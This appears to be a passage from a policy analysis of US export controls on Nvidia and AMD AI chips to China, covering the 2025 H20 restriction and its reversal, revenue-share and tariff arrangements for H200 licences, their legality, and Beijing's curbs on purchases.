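If chips are scarce, a ban on selling them to one country may cost the chipmaker very little. Suppose a firm can make 100 chips, customers at home and in friendly countries want all 100, and Chinese customers want another 20. If the government bars sales to China, the firm still sells 100 chips, perhaps at a slightly lower price because fewer customers are bidding. But if customers outside China want only 90, the firm loses 10 sales.

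This works only if other customers want the product the firm was going to sell in China, or if the firm can use the same factory capacity to make something they do want. The firm also needs enough notice to switch before it has built the chips.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China and told investors on its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the chip had no other market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on the call that the company could neither sell nor repurpose its existing stock, Fortune (2025) reported. The analyst Richard Windsor, quoted by Mobile World Live, estimated the H20's computing throughput at 14% of that of a top Nvidia chip. A customer who can buy an H100 has little reason to buy about seven H20s to match it, then pay for the extra space, power and networking. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, also complained that the government gave the company no grace period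 to sell its stock. A grace period would have let Chinese companies stockpile more of the chips.

He was not entirely right, because a customer outside China did buy the chip. In the following quarter, Nvidia sold that customer about $650 million of H20s and reversed $180 million of the earlier charge (Nvidia, 2025). The sale replaced only about 6% of the $10.5 billion.

The scarcity argument applies better to chips that Nvidia had not yet built. Given a few months, it could use its suppliers' factory capacity for its newer Blackwell chips instead, which customers elsewhere were eager to buy. Its results fit this. In the quarter to July, it had expected revenue of $45 billion without any H20 sales to China, and it took in $46.7 billion. The next quarter's revenue was $57 billion, 62% more than a year before, with hardly any H20 sales. These results don't prove the argument, because demand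 for Blackwell was growing so fast that Nvidia might have sold just as many without the freed capacity, in which case H20 sales would have added to its revenue.

Nvidia therefore suffered a large one-time loss on finished stock and a continuing loss that was probably much smaller. It still had an incentive to lobby against the restriction after taking the charge in May. The company still had the chips and had already recorded their full cost as a loss, so almost every dollar it earned from selling them would count as profit. That incentive would remain until the stock became obsolete.

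Earlier controls had made Nvidia more vulnerable to the H20 restriction. The government's 2023 limit still allowed sales of weaker chips, so Nvidia developed one for China alone. When the government tightened its controls in 2025, Nvidia was left with stock that few others wanted. A penalty that denied an outsider only standard chips would cost the members' firms less, at least while those chips were scarce, because the firms could sell them to other buyers. The H200 is a standard chip, so the cost of the H20 restriction is a poor guide to what refusing H200 sales would cost.

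### The case for selling the H20 again, and the critics' replies

Officials defended the July decision mainly as a way to preserve American influence over Chinese technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", Fortune (2025) reported. The H20 runs Nvidia's CUDA platform. The more code a Chinese company writes for CUDA, the harder it is to move to Huawei's chips, so even a weak Nvidia chip may keep it from switching. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, worried about Huawei's sales abroad, said he did not want Huawei to have a "digital Belt and Road", referring to China's programme of building infrastructure in other countries. On this view, which Huang had argued for years, each Chinese customer that Nvidia loses gives Huawei money and experience to compete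 in the rest of the world.

Officials also said the H20 was too weak to matter. Lutnick called it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, and Bessent claimed Huawei already had an equivalent.

The best-known reply came from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, who had supported the April restriction. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 July, he argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips China could make for itself in useful quantities, not with other American chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He wrote that the H20 far surpassed those Chinese chips, especially in memory. He added that H20s had enabled DeepSeek to develop its reasoning model R1, and that Tencent had reportedly trained a large model on them.

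Huawei's Ascend 910C nearly matches the H200 in raw arithmetic and is much better than the H20, but the H20 has more memory bandwidth, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.2. Bessent's claim is therefore fair for training, which needs a lot of arithmetic, but less so for inference. Reuters (2025) pointed out that the H20 was still competitive at inference, which was fast becoming the largest part of the AI chip market.

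Moolenaar's argument about quantity is stronger. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress in June that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. A single American data centre, xAI's Colossus, already had more than that. If the H20 sold for about $12,000, the $8 billion in sales that Nvidia expected to lose in one quarter would have been more than 650,000 chips. Huawei's entire annual output could not have replaced them, at least not for inference. The prospect of Chinese suppliers filling the gap was therefore a weak reason to lift the restriction in 2025, though it may become a better one as Huawei's production grows.

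The argument about keeping developers on American technology is harder to judge. Moolenaar answered that Chinese firms could train models on American chips and then release the models for free, as DeepSeek had with R1, so the world might run on Chinese models even if the chips were American. In August, after four months of the restriction, DeepSeek released a version of its model with a feature for Chinese-made chips. Supporters of H20 sales could say that the restriction pushed it to do so, and critics could say that Chinese companies were going to switch whatever Washington allowed. The timing fits both accounts. But keeping developers dependent requires the Chinese government to let them buy the chips, and it was already discouraging purchases.

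Moolenaar accepted part of the argument for dependence. His July letter proposed allowing sales of chips slightly better than those China could make at scale, so the limit would move with Chinese technology. In August he added a cap to keep China's total AI computing power at 10% of America's (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, 2025). The cap deals with a weakness in any test of individual chips, since a country can make up for weaker chips by buying more. Divyansh Kaushik, an adviser at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told Reuters that a million H20s could significantly narrow or even eliminate the American lead in AI.

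Two senior Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, objected mainly to how the government had made the decision. In a letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025), they noted that the administration had called the H20 a danger to national security in April but was saying in July that Huawei already had an equivalent chip. They concluded that it had misled the public one time or the other. They also warned that allies might doubt American sincerity the next time Washington asked them to restrict their own exports. A group of former national security officials called the resumption of sales "a strategic misstep", according to WorldECR's *US lawmakers, former officials slam Trump’s use of AI chip controls* (2025).

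The arguments for selling the H20 might have justified not restricting it in April, but they don't explain the reversal in July, because the chip was the same and Huawei's output was still small.

### Why the government changed course

There are three plausible explanations: Nvidia's lobbying, the trade negotiations with China, and a real change of mind about export controls.

The argument that lobbying caused the reversal relies mostly on timing. The government promised licences within days of Huang's July meeting with Trump, and the New York Times reported that Trump had made the decision by the end of that hour-long meeting. In August, after three weeks of waiting, the licences came within two days of another meeting. The August timing is stronger evidence because the policy and the official arguments for it had not changed since July, and the obvious new event was the meeting.

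Even so, some delay was likely in any case, because BIS had been losing staff since the start of the year and had only begun to review applications in late July. The 15% payment emerged at about the same time as the meeting, and the government may have granted Nvidia's licences in exchange for the payment rather than because it was persuaded at the meeting.

Lobbying also failed at least once, since access and investment pledges did not stop the H20 restriction from taking effect. The April notice came only days after Huang's dinner at Mar-a-Lago. On 14 April, the day Nvidia announced plans to build AI servers worth up to $500 billion in the United States, the government told the company that the restriction would last indefinitely.

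The administration attributed the reversal to its trade truce with China. In the spring, China had responded to Trump's tariffs by cutting off exports of rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, phones, weapons and electric cars. China dominates the supply of these metals. The two governments agreed to a truce in Geneva in May and continued talks in London in June. Asked about the H20 on 15 July, Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Bessent described the H20 controls as a negotiating chip that the United States had used in both rounds of talks.

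Kessler had given Congress a different account on 12 June, soon after the London talks. Asked whether he had approved any export controls to gain leverage in trade negotiations, he said that controls were based on an assessment of national security and foreign policy interests. Perhaps he did not know what the negotiators were offering. Or perhaps nobody had yet offered the H20, and Lutnick and Bessent attached it to the truce afterwards because a concession to China in return for magnets was easier to defend than a favour to a company. Lutnick gave no details that would settle the matter.

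Beijing's behaviour is a reason to doubt that the H20 was a major part of the bargain. When Nvidia announced that it would resume sales, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded with a general complaint about American restrictions. Within weeks Chinese officials were pressing companies not to buy the chip. A government that had traded rare earths for the H20 would not normally discourage its purchase, though Beijing may have cared more about establishing that the United States would loosen its controls than about getting the chip.

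The evidence for a real change of view is mixed. The administration never published an assessment of what had changed since April, though Moolenaar's letter asked for one. But some officials had favoured exports from the start. In May, while the H20 restriction was in force, the administration announced it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. In August Trump said he was open to letting Nvidia sell China a version of Blackwell, and in January 2026 BIS relaxed its review policy for the H200. A one-time trade for magnets would not explain those later steps, but either a lasting belief in selling American chips or continued lobbying would.

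I think Nvidia's lobbying best explains when the restriction ended, though others may weigh the record differently. The trade truce made the reversal easier because it gave the administration something to show for it and a reason to avoid another dispute with Beijing. Officials who already favoured exports supplied the public arguments, but they had not stopped the restriction in April.

Other countries would draw different lessons from each explanation. If the government gave in to lobbying, any outsider with a large enough market for chips can hope for a similar reversal. If it lifted the restriction in exchange for rare earths, the lesson applies mainly to the few outsiders that control something the members badly need. If officials changed their minds about the value of controls, the reversal is better evidence about that administration than about chip penalties. An outsider that can't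 tell which explanation is right would probably become less confident that a penalty would last, but its confidence would fall less than if it were sure that lobbying was the cause.

### Why the controls of 2022 to 2024 survived the same objections

Huang had criticised the chip controls for years before the H20 restriction, but the Biden administration kept tightening them. In July 2023 the chief executives of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm met senior officials in Washington, and the industry's trade association publicly urged the government to hold off on further restrictions. Three months later BIS took the A800 and H800 off the Chinese market. In December 2024 it added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

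When BIS imposed the first controls in 2022, China accounted for a larger share of Nvidia's sales than it did in 2025, so the size of the potential loss doesn't explain the difference. But the earlier rules each left room for a weaker chip, and Nvidia could recover much of the lost business by designing one. In April 2025 BIS restricted the last of these chips, and Nvidia warned investors that it might be unable to design another competitive product that the government would approve. Lobbying was now its main way back into the Chinese data-centre market. A government that closes every gap in a penalty should therefore expect more pressure from its own firms than before.

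The Biden administration also faced milder retaliation from China. Beijing restricted exports of some metals in 2023 and 2024, but it did not cut off rare earth magnets until 2025. Nobody can know whether Biden's officials would have held out against a magnet cutoff.

The decision-maker also changed. Several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, usually review export control policy, and a company has to win over officials in most of them. In July 2025, if the New York Times account is right, Huang had to persuade only the president. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks inferred from the speed of the decision that Trump had not consulted the departments, but the departments may have advised him beforehand.

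A firm's chance of getting a penalty relaxed could fall sharply as more people have to agree, even if its arguments and losses stay the same. Suppose a firm has an even chance of persuading any one decision-maker. If only one person decides, it succeeds half the time. If four departments must all agree and each decides independently, it succeeds about 6% of the time. Real departments influence one another, and a president can overrule them, so the true difference is smaller.

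Access to a single decision-maker also makes policy less predictable. In April 2025 the White House reportedly shelved the restriction and then imposed it within days, and in July it reversed itself again. An outsider could not safely assume that the penalty would hold or that it would collapse. Requiring several departments to agree would make a penalty already in force more stable, but it would also make the penalty harder to impose. Members of an agreement who wanted a penalty that was easy to impose and hard to lift would have to settle it in advance and require broad agreement only to lift it.

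## Licences in exchange for a share of revenue

BIS issued licences for the H20 in August 2025 on the condition that Nvidia and AMD pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200, in return for 25%. Outsiders judging how long a chip penalty will last have to consider such payments, because a government that collects money on each sale has something to gain from relaxing the penalty.

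### The 15% agreement of August 2025

The Financial Times broke the story of the agreement, and Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported its terms for Bloomberg on 10 August in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*. According to their one unnamed source, Nvidia would pay the US 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD would pay the same share of its revenue from MI308 sales there. Trump then said he had wanted 20% but settled for 15%, and he played down the concession by calling the H20 "obsolete" (Fortune, 2025).

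The share applied to revenue, so it was a larger percentage of profit. If Nvidia earned its usual gross margin of about 71% on the H20, the payment would be about 21% of the gross profit on each chip.

The companies agreed to pay before anyone had settled how the payments would work. The White House said it was still working out the legality and the mechanics, according to Tom's Hardware. More than two weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it, Fortune (2025) reported. In a statement quoted by Capital Brief (2025), Nvidia warned that any request for a share of its revenue might expose it to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

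The government can have received very little money. In August Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if the political problems eased, according to investingLive's *Nvidia (NVDA) call now*. The government's 15% share would have been $300 million to $750 million. Nvidia eventually sold only about $60 million of H20s under the August licences, which would make the share about $9 million, and it is unclear whether Nvidia paid even that much.

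### How a payment changes the government's incentives

Relaxing a chip control brought the US Treasury no direct payment until the agreement, which gave it 15% of the revenue from each sale. Its share of the $8 billion in H20 sales that Nvidia had expected to lose from May to July 2025 would have been $1.2 billion, though stockpiling makes that a high estimate for a normal quarter. Even a full year of sales at that pace would have brought in $4.8 billion, about 0.1% of the roughly $5 trillion in federal revenue.

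The Treasury already had an indirect interest in these sales through corporate income tax. At a 71% margin, $8 billion of sales produces about $5.7 billion of gross profit, and the 21% federal tax on that is about $1.2 billion, similar to the revenue share. (Companies pay less on some foreign income, so the real figure would be lower.) The agreement therefore roughly doubled what the government stood to collect. But tax receipts arrive later and people don't generally connect them with a particular licence, while a president can announce a revenue share and take credit for it.

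A payment doesn't always strengthen the case for relaxing a penalty, because someone has to pay it. Under the condition S + B > (w × L) + O, the government in the earlier example kept its penalty because the left side was 60 and the right side was 48. The 48 was its firms' loss, L, of 40 multiplied by a weight, w, of 1.2. A payment to the government would add to O, the offers for relaxing the penalty. At a 71% margin, profits of 40 come from sales of about 56, so a 15% charge on those sales would raise about 8 and a 25% charge about 14.

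If Chinese buyers pay the charge through higher prices, and buy as many chips as before, Nvidia still gains 40 from the relaxation and the government collects the charge on top. If Nvidia pays it, its own gain shrinks by the same amount. The right-hand side of the condition then comes to:

| Who pays the charge | No charge | 15% charge | 25% charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese buyers | 48 | 56 | 62 |
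| Nvidia | 48 | 46 | 45 |

The government relaxes the penalty only if the figure is above 60, and that happens only when the buyers pay a 25% charge. When Nvidia pays the charge, the figure falls slightly, because this government values a dollar of Nvidia's profit more than a dollar of its own revenue. For a 25% charge on Nvidia to change its decision, the government would have to value a dollar of revenue at more than two dollars of security.

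Tom's Hardware expected Nvidia and AMD to pass the cost on to Chinese customers, who would probably be willing to pay. But Nvidia acknowledged that it might not be able to pass on all or any of the 15%, according to Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*. Trump seems to have valued the payment itself highly. He said that if he was going to allow the sales, he wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something".

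A payment can also lower B, the harm a government suffers from backing down in public, because it can call the retreat a good deal. Once the money is coming in, tightening the control again costs the Treasury as well as the chipmaker. The Treasury's loss hardly mattered for the H20, at $9 million, but it could matter for a chip that sold in large numbers.

### Whether the government may charge for a licence

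BIS issues licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" a licence application. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that former officials pointed to this ban as soon as the agreement became public. One of them, a lawyer named Kendler, called the legal authority "murky", even if the companies had made side deals outside the licensing process.

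The Constitution's Export Clause is a second obstacle. It bars any tax or duty on goods "exported from any State", and the Supreme Court reads that ban broadly. In 1998 the Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports, although Congress had approved it and called it a user fee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*. To count as a user fee, a charge has to bear some relation to the cost of the service, and 15% of sales is unrelated to what BIS spends reviewing an application.

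Dong adds that only Congress can levy taxes, and that a charge the president imposes to raise revenue is therefore an illegal tax, whatever he calls it.

The government could argue that nobody exported the H20 "from any State", because TSMC makes it in Taiwan and Nvidia could ship it to China from there. Dong concedes that some court decisions favour this narrow interpretation and that the Supreme Court has not settled the point. The government could also argue that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, as they might in any contract, though a company that cannot sell without a licence has little choice. Reason (2025) quoted a former export control official who said the payments smelled of "bribery or blackmail, or both", but the article suggested they might technically survive legal scrutiny.

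A court can rule on the 15% charge only if someone with the right to sue brings a case, and the companies that pay it have little reason to. If they won, the government could refuse the licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A Cato Institute article called the charge probably unconstitutional but a challenge unlikely any time soon.

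Dong argues that many others could sue, because the licences harm them and Trump has suggested he would not have granted the licences without the payments. Her examples include American AI companies that compete with the Chinese buyers, cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers, and American customers whose orders might arrive late. Huawei would have one of the simplest cases, since it loses sales when Nvidia gets a licence. The Congressional Research Service mentions only one lawsuit, which two Nvidia shareholders filed in Delaware in January 2026. They asked for access to company records and did not ask the court to stop the arrangement.

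Suing to restore the controls would also be risky, because a court might cancel the charge and leave the licences in place. Nvidia could then sell the chips without paying anything.

These legal problems arise mostly in the United States. Many countries can legally tax exports, and some, such as Argentina, do so routinely. An agreement that used export charges would therefore be hardest to carry out in the United States, whose firms design most of the chips.

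### The H200 and the 25% tariff

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). He promised the same approach for Intel and other companies. The announcement followed a summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang.

This time the government published its terms, in two documents. On 14 January 2026 Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. The next day BIS published the rule, described earlier, that moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The BIS rule contains nothing about a payment.

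The two measures work together because the H200 has to pass through the United States on its way from Taiwan to China. Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security still applies a presumption of denial to exports from anywhere outside the United States, and the chips must be tested in the United States. Nvidia therefore has to import them first, and the customs service collects 25% of their value when they arrive.

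Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation imposing the 25% chip tariff does not allow it, according to EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026). Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumers and public agencies are exempt. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), the tariff falls on chips not intended for use in the United States.

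The rule caps Nvidia's H200 sales to China at half the number American customers have received, so if they had received 400,000, Nvidia could sell China up to 200,000. The limit would stop rising once American customers moved on to newer chips. The gentler review covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't use it to sell a new chip designed only for China, like the H20.

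The cap still allows a large trade. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, puts the cap at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If customs valued each chip at $25,000, the tariff on that many would raise about $5.6 billion. Actual sales were much smaller. Financial Express (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them. The tariff on those sales would have been at most $600 million.

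The tariff answers some of the legal objections to the 15% share but strengthens others. It is based on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court accepted in 1976 that he may do this by charging fees. But the Congressional Research Service calls the authority debatable in this case, because the exemptions suggest that the tariff is not meant to reduce imports. Most of the chips enter the country only because BIS requires the testing. Supporters could reply that the tariff encourages companies to make chips for export in American factories, where they would not owe it.

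It is less clear whether the ban on licence fees covers the charge. The charge now comes from a different law and agency, but the ban's phrase "in connection with" may be broad enough to include it, and no court appears to have interpreted that phrase. Under the Export Clause, the government can argue that it taxes the chips when they enter the United States, not when they leave, but it can no longer argue, as it could about the H20, that they are never shipped from the United States.

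### A price on security

Many critics saw the payments as proof that the government would sell its security controls. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that decisions about which chips to sell China should rest on the best available security analysis and that mixing in revenue was "a bad mistake". In April 2025 officials had called the H20 a danger, and in August they agreed to allow its sale to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. If the danger was real, they had accepted it for money, which gives other companies with restricted products a reason to make offers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent encouraged this conclusion by presenting the agreement as a model for other firms.

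On this interpretation, a foreign government can also bid. Under the 2025 trade truce, the United States was to hold off new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. The charge also rose from 15% for the H20 to 25% for the much stronger H200, which is consistent with the government charging more for a larger risk.

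Trump defended the H200 sales partly by pointing to the money, saying that the United States was "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value", as Dong notes. Other officials gave different reasons. In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, repeated officials' earlier argument for the H20, that Chinese AI should run on American chips. If these reasons decided the matter, the government might have allowed the sales without taking a share of the revenue, and the 25% was a bonus.

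If the government is selling its consent, later requests are likely to come with larger offers, and it is likely to agree whenever an offer is high enough. A request to sell Blackwell chips, for example, would come with a charge above 25%. Outsiders would then expect a penalty to last only until they or their suppliers could afford to end it.

### An adjustable charge

The payments can also look like a way to make a control last. Under a ban, a government facing pressure from its chipmakers can only keep the ban or lift it. With a charge, it can make a small concession, such as cutting the rate from 25% to 20%, and keep the licences, the cap and the testing. The revenue also gives officials a reason to defend the charge, as tariff revenue does for tariffs. Requests to relax the control would then lead to bargaining over the rate and the conditions, and the control would survive.

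The tariff is also easier to enforce than the other conditions. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, whom Khawam cites, found that the buyers' promises would be hard to verify because Chinese companies can move the chips once they have them. But the customs service can collect the tariff before the chips leave the United States.

But a charge is a much weaker penalty than a ban. In the earlier example, a ban would harm an outsider by 100, and joining the agreement would harm it by 60. Suppose a 25% charge would harm it by only 20, because it would still get the chips. The outsider would then stay out even if it were sure that the members would keep the charge in place. A charge can therefore support only an agreement that requires little of outsiders. If the chipmaker absorbs the charge to keep its customers, the charge does not harm the outsider at all.

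A government that comes to rely on the revenue may also become reluctant to raise the rate. Suppose Chinese buyers would take 100 chips at $1,000 each with no charge, and one fewer for every percentage point of charge.

| Charge | Chips sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | $18,750 |
| 50% | 50 | $25,000 |
| 75% | 25 | $18,750 |
| 100% | 0 | $0 |

Up to a rate of 50%, raising the charge increases government revenue and keeps more chips out of China. Above 50%, each increase reduces revenue, so officials who want the money would resist the rates that would do most for security.

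The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, warned that an export charge would encourage smuggling and give China another reason to make its own chips. That is a fair objection if the alternative is free trade, but a ban gives buyers a stronger reason to smuggle chips and make their own.

### What the Blackwell case suggests

Nvidia's Blackwell chips are the best test so far, because they are more powerful than the H200 and Nvidia wants to sell them to China. In August 2025 Trump said he was open to sales of a less powerful version. In November 2026 the US government still barred exports of Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

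No deal on Blackwell followed soon after the one on the H200, as might have happened if the government's consent were simply for sale. This is some evidence that charging for licences to sell weaker chips can take pressure off the ban on stronger ones. The evidence isn't strong, because Beijing was restricting imports of the H200, and a share of revenue is worth little to Washington if Chinese companies can't buy the chips. Members of Congress were also pressing for tighter limits.

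Trump has since suggested another criterion. He told Fox News in November 2026 that the United States could allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once the chips were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. JawaPos' *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok* (2026) reported that he made this conditional on still being in office. His term ends in January 2029, so a three-year wait would leave the decision to his successor.

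The H200 fits the same pattern, since Nvidia was already selling Blackwell when Trump allowed H200 exports. If the government relaxes controls on a chip because it is old, it would eventually relax those on Blackwell with or without a payment, and an outsider could treat a ban on any chip as a delay of a few years. That delay would still hurt a country that wanted to compete at the frontier, but it would matter much less to one that only wanted capable chips eventually.

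There is also some evidence that revenue did not dominate the government's thinking. Bessent, whose department receives the tariff money, complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department was taking too long to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips to China, Head Topics reported, citing the Associated Press. That month the government also restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres. The 25% tariff brings in nothing from those chips, and the rule would, if anything, protect the revenue, because Chinese companies that can't rent chips abroad have more reason to buy H200s.

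Licensing Blackwell exports early for a higher share of revenue would be the clearest sign that the government was selling its permission. If it waits until the chips are old and then charges 25% again, the payment will have had little effect on when it granted the licences.

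## Beijing's discouragement of purchases

The buyer's government can keep out chips that the US has licensed for export. The Chinese government kept out most of the chips that Washington licensed in 2025 and 2026, so Nvidia sold far fewer in China than its licences allowed. A chip penalty works only if the outsider wants the chips, and Beijing's conduct raises doubts about whether China does. Its conduct also affects how much the chipmaker loses when its own government refuses a sale.

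### What Chinese officials did, in order

Chinese agencies announced only two of the steps below. The rest, including every step that directly limited purchases, come from journalists quoting unnamed people.

| Date | Who acted | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 | Official statement |
| August 2025 | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Advised companies to avoid the H20 | Press reports |
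| 15 September 2025 | State Administration for Market Regulation | Accused Nvidia of breaking antitrust law | Official statement |
| 17 September 2025 (reported) | Cyberspace Administration | Told large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D | Press report |
| January 2026 | Chinese authorities | Held up H200 shipments, then approved imports for three companies | Press reports |
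| By May 2026 | Chinese authorities | Signalled that companies should pause H200 purchases | Press reports |
| August 2026 | Chinese authorities | Let in limited numbers of H200s, case by case | Press reports |

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, asked Nvidia about "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that would let someone else track a chip or shut it down. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the agency published no evidence of any with its statement.

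Bloomberg reported in August that officials had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially in work for the government, and asking why a Chinese chip would not do. According to the Financial Times, the state planning commission and the industry ministry also advised against the chip. It also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology had offended senior Chinese officials.

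The antitrust regulator said in a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions it had attached to Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company. The finding did not limit chip sales, but the regulator released it while American and Chinese negotiators were holding trade talks in Madrid.

Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 6000D for China to comply with the US limits. Two days after the antitrust announcement, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands. A day earlier, Reuters had reported that some large companies did not want the chip because it was poor value, so the instruction may have cost Nvidia less than the full value of the planned orders.

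Beijing was less consistent about the H200. Late in 2025 Nvidia planned to send China 40,000 to 80,000 of them from existing stock, although Beijing had approved no purchases, according to a Reuters story on LexisNexis. Chinese officials temporarily stopped shipments in January. On 28 January they approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Reuters reporting cited in *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips after weeks of uncertainty* (Edwards, 2026).

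Those approvals led to no deliveries for months. Quartz (2026) reported that by mid-May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but that the buyers had backed away after direction from Beijing. Particle News (2026) attributed the pause to tighter reviews of foreign technology in critical systems, and reported that Chinese officials were suspicious of the requirement to send the chips through the United States. Either Beijing changed its position after January, or the January approvals came with conditions that the buyers could not meet.

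In July, The Information reported that Beijing planned to let the largest AI companies buy a limited number of H200s. The total might be about 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested (Zafar 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). Very few H200s had reached China by mid-July, and in August Beijing began to approve deliveries under case-by-case import licences. Most of each company's US-approved quota reportedly had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), though the companies could presumably still use those chips in foreign data centres.

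Chinese officials can tighten or loosen this kind of guidance without admitting they have changed policy. American officials have similar freedom with licences, but they have to publish their rules. Anyone judging whether Beijing's limits will last has to rely on leaks and shipment data.

### From application to delivery

The best figures on licences come from government records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, to China between December 2025 and May 2026. By 11 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved 879,868 of them, or about a quarter, according to Freedom Bunker's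 *Trump Admin Cleared 879,868 Nvidia, AMD AI Chips For China* (2026).

The approved total is close to the cap of nearly 900,000 that Khawam calculated from the American rule, so BIS may have licensed about as many chips as the rule allowed. Reuters also reported a limit of 75,000 chips per buyer. This limit seems to have applied to each supplier separately, since *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Tencent and a subsidiary could buy 75,000 from Nvidia and a similar number from AMD.

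The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia complained that approval still took more than half a year, so Washington caused part of the delay. But the licences BIS had issued by May led to almost no deliveries in the next two months.

On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few" H200s had reached China and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Existing customers could not take delivery, yet Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters the same day that BIS had approved three more buyers, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE.

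Sales picked up after Beijing began its case-by-case approvals in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 a chip, that is about 96,000 H200s, or about 11% of the chips BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together.

Two people quoted in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story published by CNA, said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports. Another source said that several big internet companies had each received about 10,000.

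The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with other evidence. At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, more than six times what Nvidia said it had sold in the quarter. Nvidia could own most of them, since a company usually records a sale only once the customer takes control of the goods. But BIS had approved about 225,000 AMD chips for ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company Didi, which leaves at most about 655,000 of the May approvals for Nvidia. To reach 600,000, Nvidia would have had to send nearly all of those to Hong Kong by November. The sources may have overstated the number, or the stockpile may include chips that BIS approved after May. Even if the stockpile were smaller, Washington would still have approved many more chips for Chinese companies than Beijing let them have.

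### Nvidia's halt in November

On 17 November Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, who was also interim chief executive at the time, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its forecast included none. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Beijing's limits are one likely cause, because Nvidia had little reason to send more chips to sit in a warehouse. But the limits probably don't explain a forecast of zero sales by themselves. If Beijing was willing to admit close to 200,000 H200s, and Nvidia had sold about 96,000, there was room for more sales.

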